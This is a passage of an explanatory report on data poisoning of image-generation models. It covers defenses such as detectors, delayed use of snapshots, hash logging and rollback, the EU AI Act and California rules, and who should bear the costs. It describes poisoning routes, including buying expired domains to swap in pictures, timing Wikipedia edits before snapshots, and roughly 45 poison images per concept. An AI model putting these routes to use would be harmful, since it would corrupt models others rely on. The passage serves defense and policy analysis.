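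A developer whose detector takes little computing can run it on every picture instead of checking samples. Without such a detector, sampling mainly catches mislabelled pictures, including any that someone swaps in after buying the domain that hosted the originals. LAION ran its CLIP filter when it built its datasets, so pictures swapped in later won't have been filtered unless the developer runs it again.

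Data crawled directly from the web has no earlier version to compare it with. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, and the agencies repeat the suggestion. An attacker would have to control many sites to get around this rule. But the rule would also exclude most of what an illustrator posts once on her own page, and it would admit a treated picture that fans repost on many sites.

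Waiting before using new data can help too. Wikipedia publishes full copies of its text on a known schedule, so a vandal can edit a page just before it is copied. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles this way. By their figures, editors reverse about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so holding each copy for a day would let developers remove most of them. A day's wait wouldn't help with images altered by Nightshade, because people can't see anything wrong with them. A developer would have to wait for a detector, and the one that worked came out 19 months after Nightshade.

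To be able to roll back a model that has gone wrong, the developer should log which pictures went into each version and keep a checkpoint from before each new batch. At 32 bytes for each picture's SHA-256 hash, a list of 600 million pictures would take only about 19 gigabytes. Tracing a wrong output back to the poison, which NIST calls poison forensics, also requires copies of the pictures themselves, because their web addresses may no longer lead to the same pictures.

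Developers who can't do all of this should begin by protecting the data they use for updates. NIST lists attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service. In each case, the attackers created the poisoned data after the system was in use and relied on its owner to keep updating it with new data. The Nightshade results also suggest that updates are the weak point.

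By the agencies' rule of thumb, a sudden, dramatic change in a model suggests an attack, while a gradual one suggests drift, in which the model slowly gets worse because the world has changed. The rule works for a bad batch of data that ruins a model's images of dogs overnight, but less well for Nightshade if thousands of artists post treated pictures over several years and each update collects a few more, because the damage could then build slowly enough to look like drift.

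### Which rules bind developers

Little of this is compulsory for an ordinary image generator.

| Rule or guidance | Binding? | In force or published | Does it reach a free image generator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15, on data poisoning | Yes | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 | Only as part of a high-risk system |
| EU AI Act, Article 53, on training data records and copyright | Yes | August 2, 2025 | Yes, if it counts as a general-purpose model |
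| EU AI Act, Article 55, on the most powerful models | Yes | August 2, 2025 | Only if it poses "systemic risk" |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | No | July 2025 | Only if the developer signs it |
| EU copyright opt-outs | Yes | June 2021 | Yes, except for scientific research |
| California's AB 2013, on disclosing training data | Yes | January 1, 2026 | Yes, if Californians can use it |
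| NIST's taxonomy of attacks | No | March 2025 | As advice |
| NSA's joint guidance | No | May 2025 | As advice |

Article 15 is the only binding rule in the table that mentions data poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change how the systems work. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning. The article doesn't name specific measures such as hashes or audits.

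The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the act, postponed these duties. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EU AI Act's *Article 15* now applies from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2, 2028, to high-risk systems in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

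An image generator for illustrations is in neither group. The generator of artificial chest scans from the earlier example might matter here, because hospital diagnostic software can be high-risk. Under this article, its maker would have to consider whether someone had poisoned its training scans, but not before August 2028.

Article 53 applies more directly to image generators. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document their training data, including where it came from and how they filtered it, and to give regulators this documentation on request. They must also publish a summary of the data and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They don't have to prove that the data is clean, but documenting its sources makes poison much easier to trace.

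The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat an image generator as a general-purpose model if its training took more than about $10^{23}$ calculations. The first Stable Diffusion was probably just below that threshold. Its training took 150,000 GPU hours, which would be about $1.7\times10^{23}$ calculations at the full rated speed of an Nvidia A100, but training programs rarely reach half of that speed. Larger generators are likely to be above the threshold. A studio that fine-tunes one with a few thousand pictures normally doesn't become a provider of a general-purpose model.

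Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, including adequate cybersecurity. The act presumes a model has this risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ calculations, a hundred times the other threshold, so these duties mainly affect the largest language models and systems built on them.

A generator isn't exempt from the AI Act just because it is free. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the amended act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a provider as someone who offers a system or model under their own name "whether for payment or free of charge". The act does exempt open source systems, unless they are high-risk, do something the act prohibits, or fall under its transparency rules. Providers of open source general-purpose models without systemic risk don't have the documentation duty, but they must still publish the data summary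 and have a copyright policy. A hobbyist who gives away a fine-tuned model may be outside the act altogether, because it covers supply "in the course of a commercial activity".

The next deadline for image generators is about their output. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, generators already on the market before August 2, 2026, must mark their pictures as artificial in a way that software can detect by December 2, 2026. These marks may help later developers keep generated pictures out of their training data, but they don't help developers find poisoned ones.

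EU copyright law allows companies to copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has expressly reserved that right, for example in a machine-readable form on their website. Developers who sign the code of practice promise to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web and not to bypass technical protections. The code is voluntary, but signing it is a simple way to show compliance with Article 53.

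Respecting opt-outs is also an easy defense against poisoned data. Artists who use Nightshade will often have opted out as well, so a developer who skips their sites avoids their poisoned images. This is harder when developers download datasets, because the programs people use to do so ignore robots.txt, as Carlini and colleagues note. Opt-outs also can't stop saboteurs, who want developers to take their images.

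In the United States, no federal law requires the developer of an ordinary image generator to check for poison. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a description of their training data, including its sources and whether they bought or licensed it, even if the service is free. NIST describes its taxonomy as voluntary guidance. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), a notice from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, says that federal agencies and infrastructure operators are "encouraged" to review the joint guidance. The joint guidance states that prescribing exact methods for filtering web-scale data is impractical for now.

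A hospital or government department could still make the agencies' guidance binding by writing it into its contracts with suppliers. A court might also consider the guidance when deciding whether a developer had been careless.

### Who should bear the cost

A sensible starting point is that whoever could have prevented the damage at the least expense should pay for it. For pictures scraped from the open web, this is usually the developer, who chooses the data, can test each update, can keep old checkpoints and earns the money if the model sells. The joint guidance also states that it is "incumbent on organizations" to keep malicious material out of the data they use.

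The maintainer of a dataset can do some of the work more efficiently. If 800 people download a dataset, one scan by the maintainer could replace 800 separate ones. Maintainers should publish hashes, recheck the addresses in their datasets periodically and warn people about any poison they find. The agencies also want them to certify at release, to the best of their ability, that a dataset is clean.

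However, making maintainers pay for ruined models would be a mistake. If LAION had to cover retraining costs for every company that ignored its advice to use the data only for research, it would probably stop publishing, and large companies would keep collecting data privately.

The maker of a poisoning tool has less control over what happens. The Chicago group, for example, doesn't know which pictures people treat, who downloads them or which models train on them. The case for charging toolmakers is stronger if they design a program for sabotage, such as one that targets medical terms, or keep promoting a program after learning that people use it for sabotage.

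Whether someone who posts a poisoned picture should pay for the damage depends on what they led the developer to expect. An artist who puts a treated picture on her own page has promised nothing to a company that scrapes it. Someone who sells poisoned pictures as clean training data, or slips them into a shared medical collection, has deceived people who had reason to trust them and should pay. So should someone who buys an expired domain to replace its pictures with poisoned ones. But the developer may never find that person, or may find someone who can't pay, and will then have to absorb the loss.

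A small studio that builds on someone else's model can't inspect the original training data. The agencies advise asking the model's developer to certify that the data contained nothing known to be compromised. A bank or an army can insist on this, but an illustrator who downloads a free model has no such leverage, and the developer has usually disclaimed all responsibility in the license. It would be fairer for the developer to pay for defects they knew about and hid, and for the studio to pay for any it adds in fine-tuning.

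### Licensed data and small developers

Licensed data makes most of these problems easier to solve. The supplier delivers image files instead of web addresses, so nobody can swap the pictures later. The developer knows whom to ask about a suspicious picture and can demand a warranty that the supplier hasn't altered any. Artists who have agreed to the training and been paid for it also have less reason to poison their pictures.

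But the supplier may be an agency that gets its pictures from thousands of strangers, and it may know little more about the pictures than a scraper would. A warranty is also worth no more than the supplier can pay, and it might refund the price of the pictures without covering the cost of a failed training run.

Small licensed collections can be easier to poison. In a collection of about a million pictures, one contributor could supply the 45 or so poison images needed, by the earlier estimate, to corrupt a typical concept. A small developer who buys licensed pictures should therefore limit how many come from any one contributor, especially for a single concept, and still run a detector.

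Price is the other obstacle. At one cent each, a million pictures would cost $10,000, about 13 times the estimated computing cost of training a small model on them. Large companies can spread this cost over many customers and negotiate better warranties. A law requiring licenses for all training data could therefore leave the market to large companies, the ones artists worry about most.

The joint guidance recommends that organizations without the resources for proper checks avoid web-crawled data until there are better ways to establish trust. That leaves a small developer few options besides licensed pictures. One is a collection of old, public-domain works from museums, in files that predate Nightshade's release. Such files cost little or nothing, but a model trained only on them would have no examples of how people draw today.
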